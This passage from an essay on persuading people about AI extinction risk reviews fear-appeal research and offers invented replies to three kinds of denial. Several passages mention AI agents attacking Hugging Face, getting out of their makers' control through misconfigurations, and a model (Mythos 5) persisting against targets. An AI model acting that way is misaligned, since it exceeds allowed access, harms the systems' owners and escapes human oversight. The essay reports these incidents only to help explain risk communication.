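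*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes a later theory that a frightened person tries to control either the danger or the fear. Someone who hears about a disease can control the danger by getting a vaccine, but if there is no remedy, they can only control the fear, for example by deciding that the disease is not so bad. On this theory, a warning that AI will kill everyone is likely to produce denial if it includes nothing people can do about it. Mendy and colleagues similarly warn that alarm about climate change without hopeful options could give people a new reason for denial.

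The opposing view is that alarming events make people take AI more seriously. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, written in 2023 after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards users, named two sceptics who had since become more worried. One was Gary Marcus, who still doubted that language models were really intelligent but disliked how quickly companies were releasing them.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides more systematic evidence from summer 2026 focus groups, in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which conservatives found unconvincing. The second described the attack on Hugging Face instead. Most participants had never heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched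 to them. But Engagious changed other parts of the script too, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The story also both informed and frightened people, so we can't tell whether the new facts or the fear persuaded them.

Research on other subjects suggests that frightening messages change attitudes more than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that such messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference. In the climate experiment in 63 countries, "doom and gloom" messages increased people's willingness to share information more than any other message did, but sharing takes almost no effort.

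Alarm did better in a field experiment on Facebook. Ganga Shreedhar and two colleagues tested adverts for the protest group Extinction Rebellion that invited 350,000 users to a talk in their city. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports that people had said they would prefer a gentle, polite message, but adverts that warned of local floods and told people what to do worked better. This mismatch is a reason to be cautious about Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, which depends on what people said would move them.

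On this evidence, frightening messages usually raise concern, and the worry that they drive most people into denial looks overstated. They seem most useful when they describe a nearby threat and tell people what to do about it. It is uncertain whether this applies to extinction, because nobody can avoid it by getting vaccinated or attending a talk.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Treating a reasoned sceptic as a denier can end a useful conversation. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes how its writer became forceful with experts and talked to them as if they were idiots, with "predictably terrible results". The writer's first attempt to discuss AI risk with a close friend who worked in machine learning also went badly. In a second, calmer conversation, the two found that they mainly disagreed about dates. The friend thought dangerous AI was about 30 years away, if it ever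 came, and that solutions would become clearer nearer the time. Calling the friend a denier would have hidden this disagreement, and the friend might have been right.

The critic loses more by trying to treat a motive instead of answering an argument. *The political psychology of climate denial* (2026) recommends addressing what drives deniers, such as existential anxiety or social identity. That may work where the science is settled. When a forecast is disputed, this approach breaks the rule of answering people's reasons before explaining their psychology, and the critic loses the chance to find a mistake in the warning.

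Sending facts to someone who lacks only a feasible way to act wastes their attention and may make them feel more helpless. The same warning can work on someone with more power. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures publicly, even though the extinction message did badly in the British trial. Parliamentarians can ask questions, propose amendments and vote, whereas most people who read the trial's message could do none of these things. This difference may explain ControlAI's success, but so may its staff's ability to answer each politician's objections in person.

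Campaigners can also lose an ally by insisting that people agree about extinction first. Participants in the first Engagious groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A woman who thinks extinction is absurd may still want companies to report dangerous incidents, and a campaigner who wants the same rule does not need to persuade her otherwise about extinction.

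### A reply to each form

These three cases are invented. They assume that the person has said enough to show which part of the warning they reject.

**Literal denial.** A man says, "AI getting out of its makers' control is science fiction." A good way to reply is to admit that it sounds like science fiction, then tell him about the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself called misaligned behaviour. The reply should also mention that the agents were not trying to seize power, because he will trust the evidence less if he later learns that it was exaggerated. If he answers, "All right, but that's a long way from killing everyone," he has accepted the fact and made a forecast, so the next step is to ask for his reasons rather than describe another incident.

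**Interpretive denial.** A security engineer says, "Those break-ins were misconfigurations." She probably knows the incidents better than her critic, so repeating them won't help. The critic can agree that bad settings let the models out, then ask what she would expect to see if bad settings were the whole explanation. If she says that a model should stop once it has good evidence that a target is real, they can check this against Anthropic's reruns. She may reply that Mythos 5's persistence shows poor judgement, not misaligned aims. The critic can then ask whether she objects to a definition of "misaligned" that covers means as well as aims, or only to applying it here. They may find that they both want the models retrained and disagree only about the word.

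**Implicatory denial.** A shop worker says, "I believe it could kill us all, but there's no point in my doing anything." He already accepts the danger, so the critic should offer no new evidence of it. The critic could instead suggest one task, such as sending his representative a two-sentence email asking for a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents, and give him the address. The critic should concede that one email will probably change nothing, since he knows that and pretending otherwise would insult him. But the email takes five minutes, and representatives notice when many people ask for the same thing. If he says that he works two jobs and would rather spend the time with his children, he has given a reason, and the critic should accept it. If he agrees that the email is worth sending, has the time and still keeps putting it off, offering to write it with him will probably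 help more than another article about extinction.
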